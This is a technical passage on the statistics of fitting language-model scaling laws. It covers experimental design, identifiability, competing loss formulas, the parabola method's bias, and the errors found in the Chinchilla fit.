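Suppose every run has D = kN with the same k. Plotted as D against N, the runs lie on a straight line through the origin. Kricheli and colleagues call this a collinear design, and also use the term for designs with several such lines. On one line, the additive law becomes

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β)

Both terms now fall as N grows, and only the difference between their exponents distinguishes them. If α = β, they merge:

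L = E + (A + B·k^(−α))·N^(−α)

The runs then determine E, α and the combined coefficient ψ = A + Bk^(−α), but any A and B with the same ψ fit equally well.

If α = β = 0.35 and k = 20, then k^(−α) is about 0.3505. The combined coefficient ψ = A + Bk^(−α) is 750.46 both for A = 400 and B = 1,000 and for A = 575.23 and B = 500, so the two pairs predict the same loss for every model on the line D = 20N. At D = 200N, k^(−α) drops to about 0.1565, and ψ becomes 556.5 for the first pair and 653.5 for the second. The second pair now predicts a reducible loss (the part above E) about 17 per cent higher. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 0.46 instead of 0.39, a difference of about 3 per cent of the total loss if E is 1.8.

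The two pairs differ far more in the compute-optimal ratio D/N they imply. With equal exponents, this ratio is (B/A)^(1/α), or about 14 tokens per parameter for the first pair and 0.7 for the second. A developer who measured only along D = 20N could not tell the pairs apart, even with perfect measurements.

α and β usually differ a little, so A and B can be separated in principle. But the Jacobian column for B is the column for A multiplied by k^(−β)·N^(α−β). The published Chinchilla exponents differ by 0.06, and N^0.06 rises by only 18 per cent over a fifteenfold range of model sizes, so the two columns are nearly proportional. Kricheli and colleagues proved that the condition number of the pair (A, B) grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. At a gap of 0.06, with the 14 model sizes in their experiments and a single ratio k between 1 and 20, the condition number was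 between 1,000 and 10,000. Estimating the exponents as well makes the problem worse. In their calculations, the confidence interval for A was then on the order of 10,000 times as wide as the interval for ψ in the merged formula.

Changing the fitting loss does not help. Fitting logarithms or reweighting the runs multiplies each run's entries in both columns by the same number, so nearly proportional columns stay nearly proportional. The proof covers any smooth fitting loss that keeps every run's weight bounded and above zero. A more elaborate formula does not help either, since a term for the interaction of N and D only adds a third column nearly proportional to the other two.

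A team whose runs all share one ratio of tokens to model parameters can still fit the merged three-parameter formula and use it to forecast larger models at that ratio. Fitting a five-parameter law to such runs can produce much larger errors, as Kricheli and colleagues found with DataDecide, a suite of models all trained at 100 tokens per parameter. The five-parameter law missed its one-billion-parameter targets by 231 per cent, while a law based on compute alone missed them by 6.5 per cent.

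### Checking a design before training

Using several ratios helps because k^(−β) then varies between runs, which breaks the proportionality. Kricheli and colleagues turned this into a test that needs only the planned ratios and a rough value of β from earlier work. For each ratio, calculate k^(−β). Let V be the variance of these numbers and m the mean of their squares. The design passes if

V ≥ (1 + m)² / κ

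where κ is the largest acceptable condition number for the pair (A, B), usually set at 100.

With β = 0.28 and ratios of 20 and 400, the two values of k^(−β) are 0.432 and 0.187. Their variance is 0.0151, above the threshold of 0.0123, so the design passes. With ratios of 20 and 100, the values are 0.432 and 0.275 and their variance is 0.0061, so the design fails.

The spread of the ratios matters more than their number, because adding ratios in the middle usually reduces the variance. Twelve ratios between 1 and 5 reach only 40 per cent of the threshold. Kricheli and colleagues therefore recommend two ratios far apart, with half the runs at each and model sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. This arrangement is best only if the formula is right. Videau and colleagues found that the additive law fitted worst where N and D were most out of balance, and widely separated ratios put the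 runs there. Adding a third ratio in the middle lowers the score but may let the team notice a bad fit.

The test is a quick approximation that treats the exponents as almost equal. Across 432 two-ratio designs, the exact condition number ranged from 0.06 to 3.4 times the approximate one. For example, the design with ratios 20 and 100 failed the test, but its exact condition number was an acceptable 80 on ten of the model sizes in the experiments. Once a team has chosen its model sizes, the exact number takes little work to compute, so the team should use it to judge the design.

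### How published designs score

Kricheli and colleagues screened 206 papers and found 24 that fitted a law in both N and D and whose training ratios they could recover. At a threshold of κ = 100, 11 passed and 13 failed. The failures include the optimiser comparison by Volkova and colleagues, DataDecide, and pilot runs for two families of open models, MiniCPM and OLMo.

| Design | Tokens per parameter | Distinct ratios | Approximate condition number of (A, B) |
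|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.04 to 341 | 151 | 18 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.03 to 56,000 | 34 | 48 |
| OLMo pilot runs | 20 to 200 | 4 | 210 |
| MiniCPM pilot runs | 10 to 60 | 6 | 330 |
| Volkova and colleagues | 30 to 200 | 4 | 380 |
| DataDecide | 100 | 1 | infinite |

The Chinchilla runs pass this test comfortably, so their design does not explain the errors in the published fit. Besiroglu and colleagues got quite different parameters from essentially the same runs, so the difference came from the fitting. Kaplan's runs also pass, but Kaplan and colleagues based their advice on model size on a separate fit to the best loss at each compute budget, and the test does not cover that fit.

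If a set of training runs fails the test, the runs only weakly determine how the loss divides between model size and training data. MiniCPM used its fit to recommend 192 tokens per parameter, more than three times the highest ratio in its training runs, and that recommendation depends directly on the division. Other predictions can still be accurate. The OLMo fit predicted the task loss of two larger models, trained at 385 and 571 tokens per parameter, to within 7 per cent.

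The count of 11 passing designs also depends on conventions. If every design is judged with β = 0.28 instead of its own reported exponent, 14 pass. If each run is weighted as in the proof, only nine do. The proof covers only designs that train every model size at every ratio. Six of the 24 do that, and all six fail. The extreme cases, such as Chinchilla and DataDecide, are therefore more informative than the total.

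### Does a varied design predict better?

Kricheli and colleagues compared two designs by training about 1,900 language models with 5 million to 77 million parameters on five collections of text. One design used 12 ratios from 1 to 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, from about 10 million to 276 million tokens, so the smallest model reached about 55 tokens per parameter. They fitted four scaling laws to each design and compared the errors on the same held-out models, just beyond the training ranges.

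The varied design had the lower error in 97.3 per cent of 1,500 comparisons. The fixed-ratio design fitted its own runs better (average R² of 0.985, against 0.953 for the varied design) but did worse on the held-out models (0.837 against 0.932). Many of the comparisons were repeats that refitted the same trained models from 30 random starts. The varied design had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 distinct combinations of text, law and training stage.

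This result probably overstates the benefit for a typical team. In a preliminary experiment with ratios from 10 to 15, closer to normal practice, the varied design did better in only 19 of 30 comparisons. When Kricheli and colleagues matched the number of runs and considered only fixed-ratio designs that failed the test, the varied design did better 68.5 per cent of the time for the additive law, and about half the time on the two specialised text collections. They also drew subsets from ten public sets of training runs, some with much larger models. At κ = 100, varied subsets did no better overall than fixed-ratio ones, coming out ahead in 50 per cent of comparisons.

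Poor conditioning was not the only cause of the gap. The largest difference in the main experiment came from Kaplan's formula, where Kricheli and colleagues attribute the error to bias, meaning that the formula's fit to the fixed-ratio runs did not carry over to other ratios. All the new models also shared one architecture, one training recipe and English text, and the largest was about a thousandth the size of Chinchilla. The algebra for a single line does not depend on model size, but the practical advantage of a varied design at large scale is still uncertain.

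Even the better design, which varied the ratio, did not produce trustworthy parameters. On Wikipedia text, the additive law implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36 when fitted to the fixed-ratio runs and as C^0.68 when fitted to the varied ones. The second fit also estimated E as zero, the lowest value the optimiser allowed, which cannot be right because it would mean that real text is perfectly predictable.

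### Which runs identify which parameter

A training run is most useful for estimating a term that makes up much of its loss. With A = 400, B = 1,000 and both exponents at 0.35, the data term accounts for 71 per cent of the reducible loss at one token per parameter, 47 per cent at 20, and 18 per cent at 1,000. Large models trained briefly are therefore most useful for estimating B and β, and small models trained for a long time for estimating A and α.

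A single run cannot determine both a coefficient and its exponent, because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. *Practical Scaling Laws* recommends finding the size parameters by varying model size N with plentiful data and training, and finding the training parameters by varying the amount of training with a large N. A study that also reuses its data needs runs with little unique text and many repetitions to measure overfitting.

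E is the hardest parameter to estimate because it dominates the loss only when both other terms are small, which requires both a large model and a large dataset. With both exponents at 0.35, halving the reducible loss takes about seven times as many parameters and seven times as many tokens, or roughly 50 times the compute. Low-compute runs have losses well above E, so the estimate of E depends on a slight bend in the curve.

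The resulting uncertainty in E can be large. *Practical Scaling Laws* fitted an eight-parameter formula to five published sets of language-model runs. For the Chinchilla runs, the 95 per cent interval for E went from 0.42 to 1.88. For one set from Porian and colleagues, whose largest model had about 900 million parameters, the best estimate of E was zero and the interval reached 2.17. Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the five-parameter additive law to nearly the same Chinchilla runs and reported a standard error of 0.03 for E. Much of that precision therefore comes from assuming the simpler formula.

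The same problem arises outside language models. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the additive law to 136 models trained on particle-physics data, each using less than 10¹⁹ FLOP. The fit could only place the floor below about 0.2, although the task, which has 210 classes, must have a floor above zero. The paper extrapolates with a value near zero but warns against reading it as the true irreducible loss.

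### Choosing each run from the results so far

Since expensive runs are informative about some parameters and cheap runs about others, a team with a limited budget has to decide which to buy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, automated this choice. Their method, SL², starts with a few of the cheapest runs and then repeats four steps:

1. Fit the law from 64 starting points and keep several distinct solutions that fit well, with an estimate of the uncertainty around each.
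2. Calculate how much the predictions for the large target models vary, both within each solution and between solutions.
3. For every run not yet made, estimate how much its result would reduce that variation, and divide by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4.
4. Make the run with the highest score and add its result to the data.

The method chooses runs to improve predictions for the target models, so it doesn't spend any of its budget on estimating parameters that don't affect those predictions. Li and colleagues tested it on 65 scaling laws from eight kinds of study, using runs that other teams had already completed. For six of the eight, the budget was 10 per cent of the total cost of the runs. For the other two, where runs cost similar amounts, it was 50 per cent.

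The method's R² on the target models averaged 0.79 across the eight kinds of study, compared with 0.34 for choosing runs at random and 0.29 for always taking the cheapest. A simpler method that also aims at the target predictions, but keeps only the single best fit, reached 0.77. Most of the improvement therefore comes from choosing runs to improve the target predictions, and keeping several fits adds a little. A budget of 1 per cent was often too small, and in a study with only 36 candidate runs it left every method with the lowest possible score.

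Fitting all the available runs gave 0.71, less than SL² achieved with a fraction of them. Li and colleagues explain that when a formula is slightly wrong, many small runs can pull the curve away from the trend at large scale. But avoiding small runs is not enough, since fitting only the more expensive half of the runs gave 0.61. Fitting only the cheaper half gave 0.32. SL² still relies on the chosen formula, and Li and colleagues warn that it may fail if behaviour changes abruptly beyond the range of the pilot runs.

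Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, addressed the narrower problem of fitting the best achievable loss as a function of compute alone, which cannot separate the effect of model size from that of data. In their example with 14 observations, one set of four gives nearly the same curve as all 14, but another set of four gives a clearly different one. Their method starts with runs that use little compute, gradually adds runs that use more, and uses a statistical model to estimate the results of runs that have not been made. With 1 per cent of the compute for the full grid, its predictions at 10²⁹ FLOP differed from those of the full fit by 1.6 per cent on average. This figure measures only agreement with the full fit, which may be wrong so far beyond the data.

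### How many models, and which checkpoints

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) derived simpler rules from existing models. They collected the losses of 485 models, fitted more than 1,000 additive laws, and tested how well smaller models in a family predicted the largest. Their best error was typically about 4 per cent, close to the 3.5 per cent by which the loss can vary between random seeds. Assuming that the largest model would match the best smaller one gave an average error of 18 per cent.

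"A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation" recommends training at least five models. It found that several small models were sometimes more useful than one large one, because a single unlucky run can distort a fit based on few models. If the budget allows, a team can also train the target model itself for about 30 per cent of its planned run. The size term is then constant, and only the data term needs extrapolating. If the budget is very small, a team can take A and α from another model family and train just one model. Predictions made this way were within 1 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, but off by 15 to 37 per cent for the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, depending on the size of the smaller model used for the fit.

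Choshen and colleagues also advise using losses from checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, rather than final losses alone, but leaving out the earliest checkpoints. For some families, such as OPT and Pythia, dropping checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from above 15 per cent to between 4 and 10 per cent. Checkpoints also help to separate the effects of model size and data, because D varies between checkpoints of the same model while N stays fixed. The Pythia checkpoints cover 0.9 to 4,284 tokens per parameter and pass the test by Kricheli and colleagues.

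The drawback is an unfinished learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues also saw in Kaplan's runs. Predictions improved anyway, but the unfinished decay could still distort β. For three of its experiments, *Practical Scaling Laws* avoided this by training each model at a constant learning rate and branching off short runs in which the rate decays over the last fifth of the compute. Each branch gives a final loss after a complete decay, and all the branches reuse the main run's training.

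Across the model families, Choshen and colleagues found that ln A rose almost linearly with α, and ln B with β. Three combinations of the five fitted parameters accounted for 99.5 per cent of their variation, so they suggested that scaling laws have fewer than five independent parameters. But poor identifiability would produce the same pattern, as it did in the refits by Volkova and colleagues, where A and α rose together.

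## Choosing a formula and an estimation method

After the training runs are finished, an analyst has to choose a formula and a method for fitting it. The formula fixes in advance how model size and data can interact, and the fitting method determines how the measured losses are converted into a recommended model size. Either choice can change the recommended number of training tokens by a factor of two or more.

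### How the formulas combine size and data

Kaplan and colleagues used a formula with four fitted parameters, N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

In this formula, a shortage of data multiplies a model's loss by a factor that depends only on N^(α_N/α_D)/D. *Practical Scaling Laws* gives α_N/α_D as 0.74, so a model ten times as large needs about 5.5 times as much data to keep the factor unchanged. The formula has no minimum loss, so its predicted loss approaches zero as parameters and data both increase.

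Hoffmann and colleagues dropped this link between size and data. The data term in their additive law covers the loss that remains because training stops short of the best possible model with N parameters, so it could well depend on N. They assumed it depends only on D because, in theory, the convergence rate of this kind of training does not depend on the number of parameters.

Videau and colleagues, who found that N and D do interact, added one parameter, the coupling exponent k:

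L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Setting k = 1 gives the additive law, and setting E = 0 and β = 1 gives Kaplan's formula. When k is below 1, more data makes each extra model parameter reduce the loss more, because the data shrinks the sum in brackets and a power below 1 is steepest where that sum is small. The equation for the compute-optimal model size stays the same, because raising the sum to a power and adding a constant does not change where its minimum falls. But the fitted values that go into the equation do change.

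*Predictable Scale* proposed a more flexible formula, Farseer, with nine fitted parameters. It keeps a power law in D but lets both the coefficient and the exponent of that power law vary with model size:

L(N, D) = U(N) + B(N)/D^(A(N))

Each of the three functions is an exponential of a power of N and has three constants of its own. At the published values, the data exponent A(N) falls from about 0.46 for a model with 100 million parameters to about 0.21 for one with 6.4 billion. U(N) replaces the floor, but it shrinks towards zero as N grows, so this formula has no fixed irreducible loss either.

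### What the floor does to the exponent

Suppose the true loss L is a floor E plus a reducible part R that falls as x^(−α), where x is model size, data or compute. On a plot of log loss against log x, the slope at any point is −α·R/L, the true exponent times the reducible share of the loss. With a floor of 1.7, the apparent exponent is half of α at a loss of 3.4, but only 13 per cent of α at a loss of 1.95. A power law fitted without a floor averages these slopes, so its exponent is too low and depends on which runs the analyst included. Its forecasts eventually become too optimistic because the real curve flattens.

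An error in the estimated floor also changes the fitted exponent. If R, the loss above the true floor, is 0.25 and the estimated floor is 0.1 too high, R appears to fall 1.67 times as steeply as it really does. If the estimated floor is too low, the fitted exponent is too small.

Videau and colleagues' fits to real runs show this exchange. With plentiful data, their coupled formula falls towards its floor with exponent kα, so kα corresponds to α in the additive law.

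| Runs | Formula | k | E | Size exponent with plentiful data | Average error on larger held-out models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer grid | Additive | 1 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.48% |
| Farseer grid | Coupled | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.47% |
| Videau and colleagues' own grid | Additive | 1 | 1.75 | 0.34 | 0.83% |
| Videau and colleagues' own grid | Coupled | 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.39% |

On both grids the coupled formula has a lower floor and a much smaller exponent. Videau and colleagues do not take the floor of 0.03 literally. They explain that none of the runs came close to levelling off, so the data determine the total loss but not how it splits between a slowly falling term and a constant.

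### What extra parameters buy and cost

The coupling exponent clearly improved predictions on these two grids but made little difference on the original Chinchilla runs. For those runs, k was about 0.77, and the average error on the largest models was 1.28 per cent with the coupling exponent and 1.16 per cent with the additive law. Videau and colleagues suggest that training recipes partly explain why the interaction is stronger in some sets of runs than in others.

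They also report that every parameter except E varied little when they refitted the formula to different subsets of the runs. Some of that stability comes from the limits they set on the search. When they fitted only the low-compute runs along two edges of their grid, the coefficient A hit the largest value allowed in every subset, 10⁴ for the additive law and 10⁷ for the coupled formula. The additive law's predictions for the most distant runs were then off by 14.6 per cent and the coupled formula's by 1.2 per cent, but the tighter limit on the additive law may account for part of that gap.

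The eight-parameter formula in *Practical Scaling Laws* shows the trade-off between prediction and identifiability more clearly. On the Chinchilla runs that used the most compute, which were held out of the fit, its typical error was 0.8 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for the additive law. But the 95 per cent interval for its training exponent β ran from 0.11 to 5.11. The formula has one term for the number of examples seen in training and another for the number of different examples available. In the Chinchilla runs these two numbers are treated as equal, and the second term hardly depended on model size, so the fit could attribute the same loss to either term.

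A flexible formula can contain a very good curve that an ordinary fit does not find. Farseer's nine parameters helped most on the grid it was designed for. *Predictable Scale* fitted the formula to that grid in stages and predicted six models outside the fitted range with an average error of 0.50 per cent, against 2.68 per cent for the additive law. One of the six had 25.1 billion parameters, about four times as many as the largest model in the fit. When Videau and colleagues fitted all nine parameters to the same grid at once, the error was 1.73 per cent even inside the fitted range, against 0.77 per cent for the additive law. They tried several optimisers, and in most of their tests the original staged procedure did not predict significantly better.

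### Chinchilla's three estimation methods

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the compute-optimal model size in three ways.

The first method uses the lower envelope of the training curves. They trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four training lengths spanning a factor of 16. They smoothed and interpolated each run's loss curve to get a loss at every level of compute the run passed through. At 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss and recorded its N and D. They then fitted a straight line to log N against log C and got an exponent of 0.50. Every point they picked came from the last 15 per cent of a run, when the learning rate had nearly finished decaying. The 1,500 points are far from independent because many come from the same run.

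For the second method, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of different sizes at each, so larger models got fewer tokens. At each budget they plotted final loss against log N, fitted a parabola, and took its lowest point as the best size. A power law fitted to the nine best sizes as a function of compute gave an exponent of 0.49. This method assumes only that each curve is close to a parabola, so it needs no formula for the whole loss surface.

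The third method fits the additive law to the final losses of all these runs at once and calculates the best size from the fitted parameters. It gave 0.46, but errors in the fit affected this result.

The small differences between these exponents lead to different recommendations. For a model with 67 billion parameters, the recommended amount of training data is 1.7 trillion tokens using the parabolas and 4.1 trillion using the direct fit.

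### Why a parabola misses the minimum

The second method became the most popular. Czech and colleagues list Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and DeepSeek among its users and examine how well it works when the additive law holds exactly.

Let w = ln(N/N*), the distance from the best model size on a logarithmic scale. At a fixed budget, making the model larger by a factor e^w makes the data smaller by the same factor, so the loss is

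L(w) = E + P·e^(−αw) + Q·e^(βw)

where P and Q are the size and data terms at the optimum. This is a sum of two exponentials, not a parabola. Since αP = βQ at the optimum, expanding the exponentials gives

L(w) ≈ L(0) + αP(α + β)·[w²/2 + (β − α)w³/6]

A parabola captures the w² term but not the w³ term, which makes one side of the curve steeper than the other unless α = β. With the published Chinchilla exponents, the small-model side is steeper. This shifts the fitted parabola's lowest point towards larger models, and so towards fewer tokens.

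The shift grows with the square of the sampling width. If 15 model sizes run evenly on a logarithmic scale from N*/m to mN*, the lowest point moves by about 0.11·(α − β)·(ln m)² in ln N. That agrees closely with the errors that Czech and colleagues found when they fitted parabolas to noise-free data and extrapolated to 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Model sizes sampled | Error in best token count, α = 0.34, β = 0.28 | Error in best token count, α = 0.465, β = 0.155 |
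|---|---|---|
| Half to 2 times the optimum | −0.3% | −1.7% |
| A quarter to 4 times | −1.3% | −6.5% |
| An eighth to 8 times | −2.9% | −13.9% |
| A sixteenth to 16 times | −5.1% | −23.1% |

Because the shift is the same at every budget, the exponent stays correct, but every recommended model size is off by the same factor.

The errors in this table apply when the sampled sizes centre on the true optimum, which a team does not know before training. Czech and colleagues also tested a centre at three times the optimal token count, using equal exponents to rule out other sources of error. With sizes from an eighth to 8 times the centre, the method overestimated the optimal token count by 2.6 per cent. Narrowing the range, which reduces the first bias, made this error larger because fewer samples lay near the true optimum.

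A misplaced centre does more harm if the displacement changes with the budget. In another simulation, the samples were centred correctly at the lowest budget but drifted to three times the optimum at the highest. This made the fitted exponent wrong too, so the error grew with extrapolation. When the exponents were also strongly unequal, the drift caused errors of up to 35 per cent in the recommended token count, even with noise-free data. Czech and colleagues point to signs of both misplacement and drift in the published curves for Chinchilla, DeepSeek and Llama 3.

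### The size of the error for Llama 3

Czech and colleagues read the data points off Meta's published plot for its Llama 3 family of language models and fitted parabolas to them. Their exponent for the growth of data with compute was 0.5368, which matches Meta's published 0.537. They then extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the training compute of the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters.

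At that budget, the parabolas gave a token count about 60 per cent higher than fitting the additive law directly to the same points, and therefore a model about 38 per cent smaller. Czech and colleagues estimated that the best split would reach the same loss with 6.5 per cent less compute. They valued the saving, about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at $1.4 million, with a 90 per cent interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. The cost is modest for such a large error in the token count because loss changes little near the optimum.

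The estimate assumes the directly fitted law is true, and Czech and colleagues did not test it by training a model at the alternative split. Unequal exponents cannot be the main cause of the disagreement between the two methods, since the two fitted exponents for Llama 3 differ by only about 3 per cent. When Czech and colleagues simulated runs with those exponents, a narrow range of sizes and a threefold drift, the waste was only 0.2 per cent. The placement of the real runs probably matters more. The two methods almost agreed after they removed points far to one side of the minimum and all points from budgets where the curve hardly bent.

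Even when it is unbiased, the parabola method uses data inefficiently. It fits at least three parameters per budget and two more for the final line, while the additive law has five in total. In simulations with equal exponents, perfect centring and realistic noise, the parabola method's exponent estimates had about eight times the variance of those from a direct fit.

### Searching only over the exponents

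Czech and colleagues recommend a direct fit that takes advantage of the law's structure. Once α and β have fixed values, N^(−α) and D^(−β) are known numbers for every run, and the law becomes a linear equation in E, A and B. Ordinary least squares then finds the best three values exactly. This technique, variable projection, works as follows:

1. Choose a grid of exponent pairs, for example 32 values of α by 32 of β.
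2. For each pair, solve for E, A and B by least squares and record the misfit.
3. Start a local search from the best pair, solving for E, A and B again at every step.

The optimiser searches in two dimensions instead of five. In the simulated example with a condition number of 3.5 × 10¹¹, the two-dimensional search had a condition number of about 11. In simulations with noise and drift, the method's worst error in the exponent for model size was 34 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for Chinchilla's direct method and 716 per cent for fitting parabolas.

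Variable projection makes the minimum easier to find, but it doesn't make the data more informative. A more serious objection is that it doesn't apply to the Huber loss on log residuals, which Mlodozeniec and Frei describe as the most common choice of misfit. The logarithm of E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) is not linear in E, A and B, and the Huber loss is not a sum of squares, so a single least-squares calculation cannot find the best E, A and B for given exponents. Czech and colleagues instead minimise squared errors in the loss rather than its logarithm. That is the best choice if noise has the same size in every run, and they found no strong evidence against this in six real experiments. But it gives up the Huber loss's protection against outliers, which they removed before most of their fits to real data.

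On 217 Chinchilla runs, switching from squared errors in raw loss to a Huber loss lowered β from 0.459 to 0.408 and E from 1.905 to 1.827. The exponent for the best model size changed much less, from 0.567 to 0.557. An analyst can also use relative errors and keep most of the method's advantage, because for small residuals the difference in logarithms is close to the error divided by the measured loss, which is still linear in E, A and B. A Huber loss then requires several rounds of reweighted least squares at each pair of exponents.

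### Detecting a wrong formula

If a formula is right, its residuals should scatter around zero without a pattern, whether plotted against N, D or D/N, and should be about as large as the differences between repeated runs. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), the additive law's residuals curved clearly when plotted against N. Adding a curvature term reduced them to nearly the level of run-to-run variation.

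An analyst can also test the additive law before fitting it. *Predictable Scale* compared the losses of models of the same size trained on D and √2·D tokens. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels E and the size term, so under the additive law the difference should be the same for every model size N. The measured difference varied systematically with N, which no choice of the law's five parameters could reproduce.

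Randomly chosen runs are too easy a test of a formula, because most of them lie between runs used in the fit. In the tests by Videau and colleagues, the additive law had an R² of 0.995 on such runs from the Farseer grid, but its errors were two to three times as large at the edges of the grid as inside it. A better test holds out the largest runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) did this with compute gaps of up to 1,024 times. The additive law's average Huber loss rose from 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ on the fitted runs to 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ on the held-out ones, or typical errors of roughly 0.9 and 9 per cent. Using a different optimiser did not improve the result.

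A poorly estimated floor, E, can also cause large held-out errors, even if the rest of the formula is adequate. To separate the two causes, Videau and colleagues refitted the additive law to differences in loss between pairs of runs, which removes E from the fit, and estimated E afterwards. On the seven most distant Farseer runs, the error fell from 2.46 to 0.79 per cent, lower than the coupled formula's 2.3 per cent. On the three most distant runs of their own grid, it fell only from 5.17 to 3.67 per cent, while the coupled formula's error was 0.70 per cent. The poorly estimated floor therefore explains most of the additive law's failure on the Farseer grid, but not on their own.

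A formula that predicts loss accurately may still give poor guidance on model size. From the Farseer grid, *Predictable Scale* concluded that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute, and noted that recent models such as Llama 3.1 follow this trend. Those models are weak support, because developers often deliberately train on more tokens than is compute-optimal. Videau and colleagues fitted their coupled formula to the same grid and found that the best ratio falls as compute rises. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, they got 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the additive law gave about 380.

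They checked the direction without a scaling formula by estimating the local slopes of the loss surface and finding where the gains from size and data balanced. Two ways of estimating the slopes gave a falling ratio within the measured range. On their own grid, however, the fitted exponents imply a rising ratio, so the direction found on one set of models and data may not hold for another.

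## Running the optimiser and computing intervals: the errors in the Chinchilla fit

After researchers choose the runs, the formula and the measure of misfit, a program searches for the best parameter values, and a further calculation estimates their uncertainty. Both steps went wrong in the third Chinchilla method, which fits the additive law directly. The errors went uncorrected for two years, until Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found them in 2024 without access to the original data.

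### Rebuilding the runs from a figure

Hoffmann and colleagues published their runs as a scatter plot, with one dot per run, rather than as a table. Each dot's position gives the run's compute C and model size N, and its colour gives the final loss. The file stores the plot as drawing instructions, so Besiroglu and colleagues could convert it to another vector format and read off each dot's exact coordinates and colour code. The number of training tokens is then C/(6N).

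The colours are the less precise part. The scale has 256 shades spread logarithmically over losses from 2 to 5, so neighbouring shades represent losses about 0.36 per cent apart. Rounding to the nearest shade can shift the logarithm of a loss by up to 0.0018, which is more than the Huber cut-off of 0.001. This rounding adds scatter to the refit but should not shift all the losses in the same direction.

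The model-size axis has no tick marks, so the team assumed each label was vertically centred on its value. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, repeated the extraction and at first got model sizes that differed by about 10 per cent. The first extraction was based on the assumption that a dashed line in the plot marked exactly 40 billion parameters. A neighbouring plot put the line at 39.554 billion, which was enough to explain the difference and agrees with the original calibration. The post's refit with the altered sizes is still useful as a sensitivity test. It changed A from 482 to 370 but the exponents by no more than about 0.02.

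The extraction gave 245 runs, and Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five of them. These were large models trained with about 10¹⁹ FLOP on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Their losses were up to 70 per cent higher than those of other models with similar budgets, for reasons nobody outside DeepMind knows. The additive law fits poorly at extreme ratios, which is a reason to leave these runs out, but such runs are also the most informative about the data term.

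### The two sets of parameters

The published formula gives the exponents to two decimal places. The paper's source file contains more digits, which gives two versions of the original fit to compare with the refit. Standard errors are in brackets, and the last row is calculated from the exponents above it.

| Fitted parameter | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, all 245 runs |
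|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) | 463.3 (145.0) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.018) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.054) |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.452 | 0.456 | 0.513 | 0.567 |

When each parameter is tested separately, only E and β differ significantly between the original fit and the refit. The uncertainty in B is so large that even a fivefold difference is not significant. But a joint test that accounts for correlations between the errors decisively rejects the original values. The p-value is about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁰ even when the refit includes the five outliers, which make it less certain. The test assumes that the reconstructed runs are a random subset of the more than 400 that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

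The outliers matter more to the refit than Besiroglu and colleagues suggest. They report that their main conclusions hold with or without the outliers, and print a = 0.512 for both fits. But the exponents they print for the fit to all 245 runs give a = 0.567. For the same fit, their text reports an optimal ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter, while the parameters in their table give about 6 at the compute budget used for Chinchilla. The case against the original fit still holds when the outliers are included, but the refit agrees closely with 20 tokens per parameter only when they are left out.

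### Why the search stopped early

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the logarithms of A, B and E, which avoids mixing numbers in the hundreds with exponents below one. They also checked that the best of their 4,500 starting points was not at the edge of the grid. These sensible precautions do not protect against searches that stop before reaching a minimum, because the analyst then keeps the best of 4,500 unfinished searches.

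Their optimiser was L-BFGS, which moves downhill using the slope at the current point and an estimate of the curvature built up from recent steps. A common version, L-BFGS-B, stops when

(f_k − f_(k+1)) / max(|f_k|, |f_(k+1)|, 1) ≤ ftol

where f_k is the fitting loss after step k and ftol is a tolerance. The documentation of Qiskit, a quantum-computing library that offers the same algorithm, gives this rule. In SciPy's *minimize(method='L-BFGS-B')*, a widely used implementation, the default tolerance is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹.

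Because of the 1 in the denominator, the stopping rule measures relative improvement when the fitting loss is above 1 and absolute improvement when it is below 1. Below 1, dividing the whole fitting loss by a constant therefore makes the search stop sooner, even though the best parameters are the same.

The original analysis did this by averaging the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. Suppose a typical run misses the curve by 0.5 per cent. Its Huber loss is 0.001 × (0.005 − 0.0005), or 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the average over all runs is about the same. The search then stops once a step reduces the average loss by less than 0.05 per cent. A step along the flat directions of A and B can easily fall below that threshold while the coefficients are still far from their best values. The sum over 240 runs is about 0.0011, so with the same tolerance the search would continue until a step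 reduced the sum by less than 0.0002 per cent.

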